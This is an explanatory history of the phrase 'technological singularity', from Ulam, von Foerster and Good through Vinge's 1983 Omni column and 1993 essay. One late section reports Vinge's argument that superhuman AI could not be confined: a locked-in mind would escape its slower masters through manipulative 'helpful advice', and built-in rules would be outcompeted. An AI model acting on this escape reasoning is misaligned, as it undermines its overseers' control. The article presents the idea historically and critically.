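# How the term "technological singularity" spread from a 1983 Omni column into science fiction, futurism and AI

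## What "singularity" meant before 1983

The technological singularity is a hypothetical turning point in history that would come when technology produced intelligence greater than human. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction novelist, used the word this way in a column for the magazine Omni in January 1983. Novelists, futurists, AI researchers and eventually the heads of AI companies later adopted it, often with other meanings. The word was much older. Mathematicians used it for points where a function becomes infinite or otherwise irregular, and physicists for places where their description of space and time no longer works. At least two publications, in 1958 and 1960, had already applied it to the future of humanity. The idea of runaway machine intelligence had also appeared in print, under a different name.

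### In mathematics and physics

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function has no value or stops behaving regularly in some other way. The function 1/x has one at zero. As x shrinks from 0.1 to 0.01 to 0.001, 1/x grows from 10 to 100 to 1,000, and at zero it has no value. The absolute value of x never becomes infinite near zero, but it also has a singularity there because its graph has a sharp corner and so no single slope.

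In the theory of functions of complex numbers, an essential singularity is a point near which a function neither approaches a finite value nor grows steadily toward infinity. The standard example is e^(1/x) at zero. As x approaches zero from the positive side, the function grows without limit, and from the negative side it shrinks to zero. If x may be complex, the function comes as close as one likes to any number within every neighborhood of zero, however small. Knowing the function on one side of the point does not let a mathematician extend it straight through.

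The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Singularities and Black Holes* (2009) broadly defines a singularity in physics as a breakdown in the geometry of spacetime or in some other basic physical structure. It adds that many physicists picture a singularity as an edge of spacetime, although that picture is hard to make precise. General relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, makes such breakdowns unavoidable in some real situations. The best-known singularity lies inside a black hole, the remnant of a collapsed massive star. Astronomy students learn of it as a point of infinite density and zero volume, for instance in Lumen Learning's *Black Holes*.

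A black hole's event horizon is a boundary that nothing inside, including light, can cross outward, so an outside observer never learns what happens within. Physicists treat the horizon and the singularity as separate things. The theorem that Roger Penrose proved in 1965, which made singularities respectable, concerns paths of light that come to an end and does not involve horizons. Later discussions of a technological singularity often conflate the two. A quantity growing toward infinity is a singularity in the mathematical sense, but a prediction horizon, the point beyond which people today cannot foresee or understand events, is much more like an event horizon.

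The physicist James Clerk Maxwell had applied the vocabulary to human life by 1873. His essay of that year, *Determinism and Free Will*, describes "singular points" at which influences too small to measure produce results of the greatest importance. His examples include a rock balanced on a mountainside, a spark that kindles a forest and "the little word which sets the world a fighting". Maxwell's singular points are points of instability. They involve no infinity or acceleration, and a life or a society can have any number of them.

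### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

Whether a growing quantity runs into a singularity depends on how its growth responds to its size. Suppose first that a quantity x grows in proportion to itself, like money at compound interest:

dx/dt = kx, which has the solution x(t) = x0·e^(kt).

Here x0 is the starting amount and k is a positive constant. For any date t, e^(kt) is finite. The quantity doubles at a constant interval of (ln 2)/k years.

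Now let the growth go with the square of the size:

dx/dt = kx².

Dividing by x² and integrating from time 0 to time t gives 1/x0 − 1/x = kt, and therefore

x(t) = x0/(1 − k·x0·t).

The denominator falls to zero at t = 1/(k·x0), where x becomes infinite. Mathematicians call this hyperbolic growth, and they call the date a finite-time singularity. The first doubling of x takes 1/(2k·x0) years, and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before. Since 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 and so on adds up to 1, infinitely many doublings fit into the first 1/(k·x0) years.

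With x0 = 1 and k = 0.01 per year, both curves start out growing at 1 percent a year:

| Year | Exponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 50 | 1.65 | 2 |
| 90 | 2.46 | 10 |
| 99 | 2.69 | 100 |
| 100 | 2.72 | infinite |

The exponential curve is still finite at year 100 and reaches about 22,000 in year 1,000. The inventor Ray Kurzweil popularized the word in the 2000s with growth curves from the exponential family, which have no singularity in this strict sense.

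No real quantity reaches infinity. In *Super-Exponential Growth in Models of a Binary String World*, Villani and Serra (2023) point out that modelers still use diverging equations, understanding that the assumptions behind them will fail before the critical date and another model will be needed. An infinity in the formula therefore indicates that something will change, but not what will change. Villani and Serra also warn that a logistic curve, which eventually levels off, can look exponential for quite a long time, so the early part of a curve is poor evidence of how it will end.

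Halley (2026), in *Hyper-exponential growth in an epidemic model*, puts the possibilities into one equation for a population N:

(1/N)·dN/dt = r·N^α.

The left side is growth per head. If α is zero, growth per head stays constant and the population grows exponentially. If α is negative, crowding slows growth and the population levels off. If α is positive, every addition speeds up the next, and the population becomes infinite in finite time. Biologists can easily find causes for a negative α, such as hunger or competition, but as Halley notes, causes that would keep α positive for long are much harder to find.

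### The doomsday formula of 1960

Three members of the electrical engineering department at the University of Illinois proposed such a cause for human beings. In *Doomsday*, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) began with the usual assumption that crowding lowers growth per head, which fits fruit flies in milk bottles well enough. But they argued that creatures that communicate can form coalitions, until the whole species plays a two-person game with nature as the opponent. A larger population would then improve technology and make lives safer, which would increase the population further, so α is positive in Halley's notation.

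To test this they collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and found the best-fitting curve:

N(t) = 1.79×10^11 / (2026.87 − t)^0.99.

The exponent was 0.990 ± 0.009, almost exactly the hyperbolic case. The uncertainty was 0.14×10^11 for the constant in the numerator and 5.5 years for the critical date. The data points had a root-mean-square deviation of about 7 percent from the curve. Von Foerster and his colleagues called the critical date "doomsday" and set it, in the paper's full title, on Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026. They also referred to the "interesting singularity" due around 2027 when they asked how far anyone could trust the extrapolation.

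For the start of 1960, the formula gives 1.79×10^11 / 66.87^0.99, or about 2.8 billion people, when the real population was roughly 3 billion. For the start of 2025, it gives 1.79×10^11 / 1.87^0.99, or about 96 billion, nearly twelve times the real population of about 8.2 billion. For mid-2025, it gives 131 billion.

However, the formula matched the real population well for three decades, which concealed that the mechanism behind it had already stopped working. At the start of 1994, halfway between publication and doomsday, it gives about 5.6 billion, close to the true figure. Willms's *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* even puts the real population ahead of the formula at that point, although population growth had begun to slow between 1965 and 1970. The real population had built up a lead because it grew by about 2 percent a year in the late 1960s, faster than the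 formula's rate of 0.99/(2026.87 − t), which is 1.5 percent in 1960. Then the real rate fell while the formula's rate kept rising, to 3 percent in 1994 and 53 percent at the start of 2025.

Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, quotes the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen, who says the choice of day for doomsday was a joke, since 13 November was von Foerster's birthday and an error of five and a half years either way makes an exact date meaningless. The cybernetics researcher Luis Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, had discussed the paper with von Foerster and calls it tongue-in-cheek. In his account, von Foerster wanted people to curb population growth before finite resources did, and thought that forecasts from past data fail for systems that adapt.

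The text supports Rocha. "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" runs the curve backward to a lone "Adam" some 200 billion years ago, several times the age of the universe as astronomers then estimated it. It assures pessimists that their great-great-grandchildren will not starve, since they "will be squeezed to death". The last section proposes a "peoplo-stat", a control mechanism that would hold population steady by cutting the average family to a little over two children. Cohen objects that von Foerster left no room for people choosing to have fewer children. This is a fair criticism of the formula but a less fair one of the paper, since its last section recommends that people have fewer children.

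By 1960, readers of *Science* had seen the word "singularity" used in its exact mathematical sense for a date in the human future. The quantity that became infinite was the number of people, and machines played a part only through the general progress of technology.

### Ulam's report of von Neumann

A looser use had appeared two years earlier, in a memorial article that the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam wrote for the American Mathematical Society about his friend John von Neumann. Von Neumann had created much of game theory and helped to design the first electronic computers. In *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology and the changes in how people live. He wrote that these made humanity appear to be nearing "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which life could not go on in its familiar form.

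Ulam gives the subject only that one sentence, between von Neumann's worry that people might some day stop caring about abstract science and a paragraph on his sense of humor. Ulam does not date the conversation, and he leaves open whether the phrase was von Neumann's or his own summary. The article was not a careful transcript either. When Ulam (1957) sent a first draft to the physicist Robert Oppenheimer that December, he apologized that he had a deadline to meet and that it was "written in haste". Later writers who present the words as a direct quotation from von Neumann claim more than the evidence supports.

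The sentence also does not mention machine intelligence. Lack of interest is unlikely to explain the omission, since elsewhere in the article Ulam describes von Neumann's work on computing, his unfinished theory of automata and his curiosity about the nervous system. Vinge later pointed out that the sentence is about technology and ways of life in general, not thinking machines.

Another remark in the article may help explain the odd choice of "essential". Ulam writes that von Neumann's great knowledge of history shaped his views of the future through "a sort of analytic continuation". In mathematics, analytic continuation extends a function beyond the region where it is already known, and a singularity is a point where the extension fails. Together, the two passages suggest a point past which even von Neumann could not extrapolate. Ulam never connects them, so this is only a plausible reading.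 If it is right, the 1958 sentence describes something closer to a prediction horizon than to the infinite populations of 1960.

### Good's intelligence explosion

The argument about machines came from I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on breaking German codes during the Second World War. It is the core of his 1965 essay, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*.

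Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design better ones still, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, "provided that the machine is docile enough to tell us how ...". He added that this point was seldom made outside science fiction, and that it is sometimes worthwhile to take science fiction seriously.

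The argument is weakest between the second step and the explosion. By definition the machine designs better than any human being, but that doesn't guarantee that it can design something better than itself, or that its successor will find the next improvement as easy. If each generation adds only half as much as the one before, the total gain never exceeds twice the first. Even if every generation is twice as capable as the last, the speed of growth depends on how long each takes to build. If each takes two years, growth is exponential. If the first takes two years and each later one takes half as long as its predecessor, infinitely many generations fit into four years, and the curve has a finite-time singularity like the one in the population formula. The feedback is also of the same kind, with machine designers in place of people.

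Good called the outcome an "intelligence explosion", a metaphor that conveys speed and violence rather than the limits of foresight. He did not use the word "singularity" for it or formulate the process as a law of growth. Much of the essay deals with more practical matters, such as how a machine might store and recall meanings, which he expected to require very large artificial neural networks. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, and he opened by claiming that human survival depended on building one early.

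### Vinge and Omni

Vinge, born in 1944, earned a doctorate in mathematics at the University of California, San Diego, in 1971. The next year he began teaching at San Diego State University, where he gradually moved from mathematics to computer science. By then he had been selling stories for several years. "Bookworm, Run!", which the science fiction magazine Analog printed in 1966, follows an escaped laboratory chimpanzee whose brain experimenters have linked to a large computer. He can use the computer's information to outwit many of the people chasing him. The story depicts intelligence amplification, which means using technology to make a living mind more intelligent rather than building a separate AI.

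"True Names", Vinge's 1981 novella, depicts greater-than-human minds of both biological and artificial origin. Its hackers meet in a shared virtual world and guard their legal identities, because anyone who learns a hacker's identity gains power over that hacker. To fight an opponent known as the Mailman, two of them seize so much of the world's computing capacity that their own minds grow far past the human range. The Mailman turns out to be a leftover government program that has been growing by itself. Vinge wrote the novella before he had a name for what such minds would do to history.

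Omni gave Vinge a wider readership than Analog could. Kathy Keeton and Bob Guccione, the publishers of Penthouse, had launched it in October 1978 as a glossy monthly that mixed science reporting, interviews with researchers, forecasts, fiction and regular coverage of UFOs and the paranormal. It paid well and attracted strong writers, publishing George R. R. Martin's "Sandkings" in 1979 and William Gibson's "Johnny Mnemonic" in 1981. Its circulation was several times that of the specialist science fiction magazines, and many of its readers were neither scientists nor regular readers of the genre.

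## The January 1983 column and who used the term first

Omni invited guests to write "First Word", an opinion column near the front of the magazine. Vinge wrote the January 1983 column, which appeared on page 10 and ran to about 900 words. He called it "My first in-print fling at the Singularity" in *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, an annotated list on his university web page.

Later writers usually quote the same five sentences, about a tenth of the column. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction reproduces them in its entry *Singularity*. Vinge first forecasts that people will soon create intelligences greater than their own. He infers that human history will then have reached "a kind of singularity" and that the world will pass far beyond human understanding. He adds that this makes realistic stories about an interstellar future impossible, and that a novelist who sets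 a story more than a century ahead needs a nuclear war in between.

### Intelligences greater than our own

Vinge said only that the change would come "soon", but his remark about fiction implies a rough limit. If every story set more than a century ahead needs a war to explain why readers can still follow events, then without a war the change should come by about 2083.

He wrote that people "will" create such minds, without attaching any condition. He was more careful in a 2003 interview with the writer Jayme Lynn Blaschke for the magazine Strange Horizons. He called the creation of such beings very likely in the near future, but said the singularity "may not happen at all". He also denied that his training in mathematics gave him any special authority on the matter.

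The five sentences do not mention machines. The word "intelligences" could refer to an enhanced human or animal mind, like the chimpanzee in "Bookworm, Run!", as well as to a computer. Vinge's idea was still this broad in 2012, when he described at least five routes to the singularity in the Lightspeed interview *Vernor Vinge*. One was building an intelligent machine, another was improving human memory and clarity of thought through biology, and a third was the internet together with its billions of users. Summaries that present the passage as a prediction about AI alone therefore narrow its meaning.

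In the quoted passage, Vinge's singularity requires only one event, the creation of a mind that surpasses human intelligence. He doesn't describe machines that each design a better one, as Good did, and he doesn't say there how fast improvement would happen or what the new minds would do next.

This leaves a gap in the reasoning. A mind only slightly more intelligent than people might be no harder to understand than a brilliant colleague, whose work others can usually follow once somebody explains it. The new minds would have to start far ahead of people, or improve quickly after they appeared, to carry the world far beyond human understanding. Good's loop could explain the quick improvement, but it isn't in the five sentences.

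### The black hole comparison

Vinge compared the transition to "the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole" and called both impenetrable, a word that describes what an observer can find out. He did not draw on the infinite density there, and the quoted passage contains no quantity that could grow to infinity the way population did in the 1960 formula. The comparison therefore supports a claim about the limits of foresight, but not the claim that technology will advance infinitely fast or along any particular curve.

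Vinge's later explanations agree with this reading. In a 1995 Wired interview, included in Elon University's collection of early predictions about the internet, he said he used the word because things are "completely unknowable beyond that point". In the 2012 interview with Lightspeed, he recalled that he had thought of black holes because so few kinds of information come out of them. Under general relativity, an outside observer can measure the mass, electric charge and spin of a settled black hole, and almost nothing else about it. The world after superhuman intelligence seemed to him a social or technological case of the same thing.

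That explanation fits the event horizon, which hides what is inside it, better than it fits the center. The two pictures lead to different conclusions about history. If the singularity resembles the center, today's models of society stop working there, but a better model might reach further, just as many physicists hope that a quantum theory of gravity will describe what happens inside black holes. If it resembles the horizon, the limit depends on where the observer is. According to general relativity, a traveler who falls into a very large black hole notices nothing special when crossing the horizon.

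A friend of Vinge's who worked in robotics made an objection of this second kind. Vinge told Lightspeed that the friend accepted all his claims except the one about unintelligibility, because the world would stay intelligible to anyone "riding the curve of increasing intelligence", as the friend intended to do. Vinge granted the point for people who raise their own intelligence with technology, so the claim now applies only to "the likes of you and me", meaning people as they are now.

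Vinge meant that present-day people would be unable to understand the world after the singularity, a stronger claim than that the future is hard to predict. Inventions have always had unexpected consequences, he told Lightspeed, but people could understand them once they arrived. If a time machine brought Mark Twain into the 21st century, he would come up to speed in a day or two. No one could bring a goldfish up to speed, and present-day people would be in the goldfish's position after the singularity.

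The goldfish illustrates the claim but does little to prove it. Its lack of language may explain the failure better than the size of the gap in intelligence does. People do have language, so they might understand a simplified account from a much more intelligent mind, much as patients understand doctors. The phrase "greater than our own" leaves open the disputed question of whether superhuman minds would be to people what people are to goldfish, or what modern people are to Twain.

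Vinge had given a different reason in a January 2001 statement to the science fiction magazine Locus, quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction. He said that things would change very soon after merely human-equivalent intelligence arrived, and that the future would be "in some sense unknowable" because the creative impetus would no longer come from people. This argument does not require an intelligence that surpasses ours or that we cannot understand. It is also weaker, since nearly everyone already lives among inventions that other people made and can learn how they work.

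### Why a story needs a nuclear war

Vinge wrote that the singularity "already haunts a number of science-fiction writers". He reasoned that if people create greater-than-human intelligence before they can travel between the stars, any starfaring society will include minds that neither the author nor the reader can understand. He told Blaschke that interstellar and even interplanetary empires now seemed to belong to a post-human era, which was sad because he and his audience were not post-human. The problem does not arise for an author who expects progress in computers to stall or starships to come first.

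The nuclear war is a plot device that delays the singularity, and Vinge was not predicting one. His sentence about it is awkward, since it requires both a war and "progress enough so that the world remains intelligible". The interview with Blaschke is clearer: an enormous disaster throws society back to a lower level of technology, and the author can then describe a mixture of old and new devices that readers can follow.

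Still, the remark implies that the writer expected the singularity to be very hard to stop in reality, since he could think of nothing milder than a nuclear war that would postpone it.

Vinge's claim about other writers is easier to check than his forecast, because it concerns books that already exist. He told Blaschke that in hard science fiction, the branch of the genre that tries to respect known science, readers can often see where an author has added something to keep the background intelligible. Either superhuman minds have never appeared in the story's world, or the author forcibly keeps them out of the story. He did not think these writers had learned of the problem from him, but that people who thought about technical progress in the late 20th century mostly ran into it independently.

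### The panel of 1982

The five sentences contain "a kind of singularity" and "this singularity", but not "technological singularity". Writers use "a kind of" to introduce a comparison that is new to their readers, and would not have needed it for a name already in use.

By Vinge's account, however, he had already used the full phrase in public. He told Locus in 2001 that he first used it in 1982, "on a scientific panel". He told Blaschke that this was at AAAI-82, that year's conference of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence, held at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. He named three other participants to Lightspeed: Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, and the science fiction writers Robert Sheckley and James Hogan. He thought the comparison with a black hole had probably occurred to him while he was talking.

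The association's own records confirm that it held its second national conference on August 18–20, 1982, at Carnegie Mellon and the University of Pittsburgh. AAAI's conference page lists the organizers and the program committee but no panels, so there is independent support for the date and place, while the account of the panel depends on Vinge's memory. He gave the earliest of these three accounts more than 18 years after the event, and in 2012 he qualified his claim to have used the term there first with "I think".

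Even so, there is little reason to doubt him. The three accounts are consistent, and the column appeared within five months of the conference. His claim was also modest. He told Lightspeed that the idea of superhuman machine intelligence went back at least to the 1950s, that the idea that it would be beyond understanding was probably around too, and that the term was the only thing he said on the panel that made a special difference. Without a recording or a witness, nobody can establish whether he said "singularity" or "technological singularity" that day. He recalled the longer form in 2001 but spoke only of "the term" in 2003.

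Two of the other panelists had ties to Omni. Sheckley had been its fiction editor, and according to the SF Encyclopedia, Ellen Datlow took over in July 1981, when he went on leave. Minsky wrote a "First Word" column three months after Vinge's, and the bibliographic site Author Wars lists Minsky's as *First Word (Omni, Apr 1983)*. One of them may have pointed Vinge to the magazine or brought him to its editors' attention, but that is a guess.

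### Who coined it

Several people have a claim to priority, depending on whether the question concerns the word, the two-word phrase or the idea of greater-than-human intelligence.

| Candidate | "Singularity" applied to the human future | "Technological singularity" | Intelligence greater than human | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ulam on von Neumann, 1958 | Yes | No | No | Print, reporting an undated conversation |
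| The population formula, 1960 | Yes | No | No | Print |
| Good, 1965 | No | No | Yes | Print |
| Vinge at AAAI-82, August 1982 | Yes | Yes, as he recalled in 2001 | Yes | Vinge's later accounts |
| Vinge in Omni, January 1983 | Yes | Not in the passage usually quoted | Yes | Print |
| Vinge's essay, March 1993 | Yes | Yes, in the title | Yes | Print |

The word comes from Ulam's article, whether or not von Neumann had used it in conversation. The idea of runaway machine intelligence was in Good's essay, and Vinge told Blaschke that Good had done "a very clear-cut job" with it. Related ideas also appeared early in fiction. The reading list in Vinge's *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005* (2005) puts Poul Anderson's story "Kings Who Die" ahead of Vinge's own "Bookworm, Run!" under intelligence amplification.

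Vinge joined the word "singularity" to the idea. The earliest printed evidence of this is from January 1983, though by his own account he had already done it in August 1982. Either date rules out his 1993 essay as the origin. Because that essay has "technological singularity" in its title, the phrase had its present meaning by March 1993 at the latest.

The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction lists the column as its earliest quotation and includes a request to readers for anything older. It defines the term broadly as the point at which technological innovation radically transforms society, then more narrowly as the point at which AI outpaces human intelligence. Ulam's 1958 sentence already fits the broad definition. The column is therefore the earliest quotation only if the definition requires greater-than-human intelligence, or if the dictionary counts only uses of the term as a name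 and excludes a single figure of speech.

Vinge distinguished his meaning from von Neumann's. In his 1993 essay, which also circulated as *Technological Singularity*, he was careful to write that Ulam had "paraphrased" von Neumann. In the Locus statement, he treated the notion as von Neumann's and said it was "not quite the same thing" as his own idea. As Vinge read him, von Neumann expected technological progress to become so advanced that the situation would be unknowable. Vinge agreed, but for him the fundamental reason was that "technology creates something that is smarter than human".

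The difference affects what would count as a singularity. On Vinge's account of von Neumann, enough progress of any sort, whether in energy, weapons or medicine, could bring one about even if people remained the most intelligent beings on Earth. Vinge's own sense of the term requires a greater intelligence, however much other progress there is. But he may also have overstated von Neumann's agreement with him. Ulam reported that human affairs could not continue in their familiar form. The idea that the future would be unknowable comes from Vinge's reading, since people may well understand a way of life that has ended or one that has replaced it.

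Vinge probably did not take the word from Ulam's article. In the Locus statement, he said he had tried to look at precursors when writing an essay for a talk NASA invited him to give in 1992 or 1993, and he mentioned Ulam's article in that context. He likewise told Blaschke that he had "discovered" Good's paper. Both remarks suggest that he learned of his predecessors after settling on the term, although he could have come across them earlier and forgotten. As a mathematician, he would have known the word from his own field and hardly needed a model for it.

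### Mistakes in later accounts

For decades, few readers could see the column. In *When Vernor Vinge Coined the Technological Singularity*, the futurist blogger Socrates (2012) thanked Josh Calder for finding the magazine and scanning the page. Socrates presented the scan as the first use of the term in its present technological sense. If Vinge's memory of the panel is right, the column was at most the first use in print.

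Another site, History of Information, dates the column ten years late. Its page *Vernor Vinge Predicts "The Singularity"* gives January 1993 in both the heading and the text, and describes the essay of March 1993 as the column's follow-up. This may be a slip prompted by the essay's date. The error cuts the gap between column and essay from a decade to two months, which makes the essay look like an expanded version of a recent magazine piece. It also conflicts with earlier evidence, since Analog printed the word with Vinge's name attached in April 1989.

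The same page contains two smaller errors. It says Vinge called the creation of "the first ultraintelligent machine" the singularity, but that phrase is Good's, and Vinge wrote of "intelligences" in the column. It also gives the title of the 1993 essay as "What is the Singularity?", although Vinge's own list has it as "The Coming Technological Singularity". Much of the rest of the page is quoted, with acknowledgment, from Wikipedia as it stood in May 2009.

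Elon University makes a similar mistake in its note on Vinge, which lists "True Names" as a 1983 science fiction book. The novella came out in 1981, before both the panel and the column. The wrong date makes it look as if Vinge named the idea before he wrote his story about greater-than-human minds.

The black hole comparison has also changed in retelling. A summary in ArtsJournal's *When Technology Is Smarter Than We Are* links it to the 1993 essay and places the singularity at the "edge" of a black hole, as a boundary beyond which the old rules no longer apply. Vinge had written "center" in 1983. The new version gets the physics wrong, because the edge of a black hole is its horizon, but it arguably conveys Vinge's meaning better, since he had in mind a boundary that hides whatever lies behind it.

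John Smart, a futurist who ran a website about the subject, got the date right but changed the explanation. In *What is the Singularity?*, Smart (2001) credits Vinge with introducing the term in 1982 and traces it to a mathematical singularity, a point where existing models are no longer valid, such as a black hole, where the equations of relativity generate "only infinities". Smart himself defines the technological singularity as the point when technological change becomes effectively instantaneous from the viewpoint of present-day people. He mentions but rejects the proposal that later events must be incomprehensible to them, which was Vinge's main claim.

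The term's meaning had begun to change much earlier, and Vinge's name had been garbled too. In Marc Stiegler's story "The Gentle Seduction", published in the April 1989 issue of Analog, a character describes the singularity as a future "envisioned by Vernor and Vinge", as if they were two people. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction marks the error in its quotation. The character defines the singularity as a time when technology changes so fast that the effort to keep up overwhelms people. That definition doesn't include greater-than-human intelligence, and it is closer to the remark Ulam reported in 1958 than to the Omni column.

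## Vinge's 1993 essay and later talks

A decade after the Omni column, Vinge developed its idea into a full argument in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), which he presented that March at a NASA-sponsored symposium. He forecast that within thirty years people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence, and that the human era would end shortly afterward. The essay is subtitled "How to Survive in the Post-Human Era", but he felt able to give less advice than that suggests.

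### Four routes and a date

Vinge expected a change comparable to the rise of human life on Earth. Its cause would be the creation, through technology, of entities with greater than human intelligence, and he saw four ways to create them:

- Researchers might build computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
- Large computer networks, together with their users, might "wake up" as a single superhuman entity.
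- Links between people and computers might become so close that one could reasonably call the users superhuman.
- Biologists might find ways to improve the human intellect itself.

The number of routes gave Vinge confidence, since one could fail while another succeeded. But by his account, every route except the biological one depends largely on better computer hardware, so a stall in hardware would slow the other three together. In notes he added to the essay in 2003, he tied the biological route to hardware too, though indirectly. The 2013 anthology *The Transhumanist Reader* includes these notes in its reprint of the essay, titled *Technological Singularity*.

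Vinge based his date largely on the steady improvement of hardware over the previous few decades. Charles Platt had pointed out to him that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years. To avoid a forecast that could be postponed indefinitely, Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. The end of that range is seven years later than his headline forecast of thirty years from the symposium, or 2023.

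Predicting a date from a hardware trend requires knowing how much computing power is enough. Vinge reported that participants in an August 1992 workshop at Thinking Machines Corporation, a supercomputer maker, disagreed widely about the power of the human brain. A minority thought the largest computers of the day were within a factor of a thousand of it. Most accepted an estimate by Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, that hardware would match the brain in ten to forty years. Another minority suspected that single neurons compute far more than people generally believe, in which case the gap might be a factor of ten billion. If computing power doubles every eighteen months, a thousandfold gap closes in 15 years, by 2007, and a ten-billionfold gap in 50 years, by 2042.

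Moravec's estimate, counted from 1992, puts the date when hardware matches the brain between 2002 and 2032, nearly the same span as Vinge's own. But Vinge also expected the software to need many false starts, so self-aware machines would arrive only after hardware had become substantially more powerful than the brain. If hardware caught up with the brain as late as 2032, his reasoning would put such machines beyond his range.

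### The runaway

Vinge argued that progress will be much faster when greater-than-human intelligence drives it, and that this progress will probably include creating even more intelligent entities in even less time. Good had described the same loop, and Vinge quoted his definition of the ultraintelligent machine in full.

Vinge based his case for great speed on a comparison with evolution. Animals can adapt and invent, but often no faster than natural selection works, because each variation has to be tried out in the world. People can solve many problems thousands of times faster by running "what if" experiments in their heads. Vinge thought machines that ran such experiments at much higher speeds would leave people as far behind as people have left the other animals.

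Vinge called the result "an exponential runaway beyond any hope of control". An exponential curve has no mathematical singularity, but Vinge gave no equation and seems to have used "exponential" to mean very fast. He called the event a singularity because it is a point at which people must discard their models and "a new reality rules", a definition that does not depend on a curve.

Vinge expected some symptoms before the singularity. Automation would take over higher and higher-level jobs, until only a small and shrinking elite did truly productive work. Radical ideas would also become commonplace sooner. When he began writing, an idea could take decades to reach the wider culture. By 1993 the delay seemed to him more like eighteen months, though he admitted that he might just be losing his imagination with age. The triggering event would probably surprise even the researchers responsible,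 whom he imagined protesting that they were "just tweaking some parameters". He had "only analogies" for the days or weeks after that, chiefly the rise of humankind.

### From human-level to superhuman machines

Vinge wrote, in parentheses, that if people can build a machine with human-level intelligence, there is "little doubt" that they can build more intelligent ones soon after. This is one of the most important steps in his argument.

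His remarks on software give this some support. If hardware runs ahead of software, the first human-level program will have more computing power than a brain, and it may think faster than a person from the start. If it doesn't, its makers can wait for faster hardware. If speeds double every eighteen months, the same program will run ten times faster after five years, without any new insight into intelligence.

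Vinge distinguished "weak superhumanity", a human-equivalent mind that merely runs very fast, from "strong superhumanity", a different and more capable kind of mind. He found it hard to say what the strong form would be like. To show why speed alone would not produce it, he imagined a dog's mind running at very high speed, and doubted that a thousand years of "doggy living" would add up to any human insight. He thought most speculation about superintelligence assumed the weak form, but that the strong form was the better guide to life after the singularity.

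The easy step therefore leads only to weak superhumanity, while Vinge's boldest claims concern the strong kind. Fast human-level minds might reach strong superhumanity by doing research. The dog is a poor comparison here because people, unlike dogs, study how their own minds work. Vinge allowed that a dog's mind might do better if someone "cleverly rewired" it before speeding it up. But nobody knew how to do the equivalent for a human mind, and he gave no reason to think that even a very fast researcher would soon find out.

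### From faster progress to an unknowable future

Change can accelerate and still be predictable. Money at compound interest grows by more each year, yet anyone can calculate next year's balance. Computer hardware had been improving in much the same way for decades, and Vinge relied on that regularity to estimate when the singularity would arrive.

Vinge therefore based his argument on the minds that would be in charge as well as on speed. Superhumanity, he wrote, is "the essence of the Singularity", and without it people would get only a glut of technical riches that they never properly absorbed. The inventions that follow would come from intelligences whose aims and methods people could not work out, just as animals cannot work out those of people.

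Yet the last part of the essay describes the supposedly unknowable world in some detail. Strongly superhuman entities would probably communicate at widely varying rates, some far higher than speech allows. They could copy and merge pieces of themselves, and their self-awareness could grow or shrink to suit a problem. Minds of about human ability would still have plenty of jobs, perhaps as components of larger minds, and some might only process signals. If these guesses are reasonable, the future after the singularity is not wholly unknowable. Vinge could still make the weaker claim that people can guess some of its general features but not what its most capable inhabitants will want or invent.

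### Why prevention and confinement would fail

Vinge wrote that "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will", even if every government understood the threat and was in deadly fear of it. He argued that each advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage, so banning it only ensures that someone else gets it first.

This seems to clash with his claim that an ultraintelligent machine would not be humankind's tool, any more than humans are the tools of rabbits. A government that believed him would gain nothing by building one first. But the advances just before such a machine do benefit their owners, and Vinge expected the decisive advance to come as a surprise. Rivals could therefore race toward it while each took only steps that looked advantageous.

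That makes prevention difficult but not necessarily impossible. Vinge considered laws and customs against building such machines, and his example of a ban came from Frank Herbert's novel *Dune*. He did not discuss a treaty with inspections, which would try to remove the fear that a rival is building them in secret.

Vinge also rejected the idea that superhuman machines could be safely confined. Eric Drexler, who had popularized nanotechnology, argued that people could restrict such machines physically or by rules and then use their results safely. Vinge asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly than they do. He thought that over some years of their own time, the prisoners would surely come up with "helpful advice" that incidentally set them free.

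At that ratio, a year for the prisoner is about 32 seconds for the masters. The prisoner has ample time to plan, but if a master spends one minute reading the advice, the prisoner waits almost two years for an answer, so an escape that depended on conversation would take the prisoner much longer than Vinge implied. The masters would still have little time to notice it, since one week for them is about 19,000 years for the prisoner.

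Vinge thought that building rules into the machine's mind, like the laws Isaac Asimov gave his fictional robots, would also fail, because rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine clearly less able than its unrestricted rivals. He expected competition to favor the dangerous models.

Vinge thought the outcome could be "pretty bad" if people can neither prevent nor confine such minds. He wrote that human extinction might not be the most frightening possibility, considering how people treat animals. He recalled Good's "Meta-Golden Rule", which was to treat one's inferiors as one would want to be treated by one's superiors, but could not find where Good had written it. He thought people would still be able to choose the initial conditions, but compared this to starting an avalanche, where a person may not know which push is the right one.

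### Intelligence amplification

Vinge hoped intelligence amplification would be a safer path to superhumanity than pure AI. He thought it was very likely easier too, because evolution had already solved the hardest problems in humans and engineers would only have to build on its solutions. He claimed that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could already get top marks on any written intelligence test.

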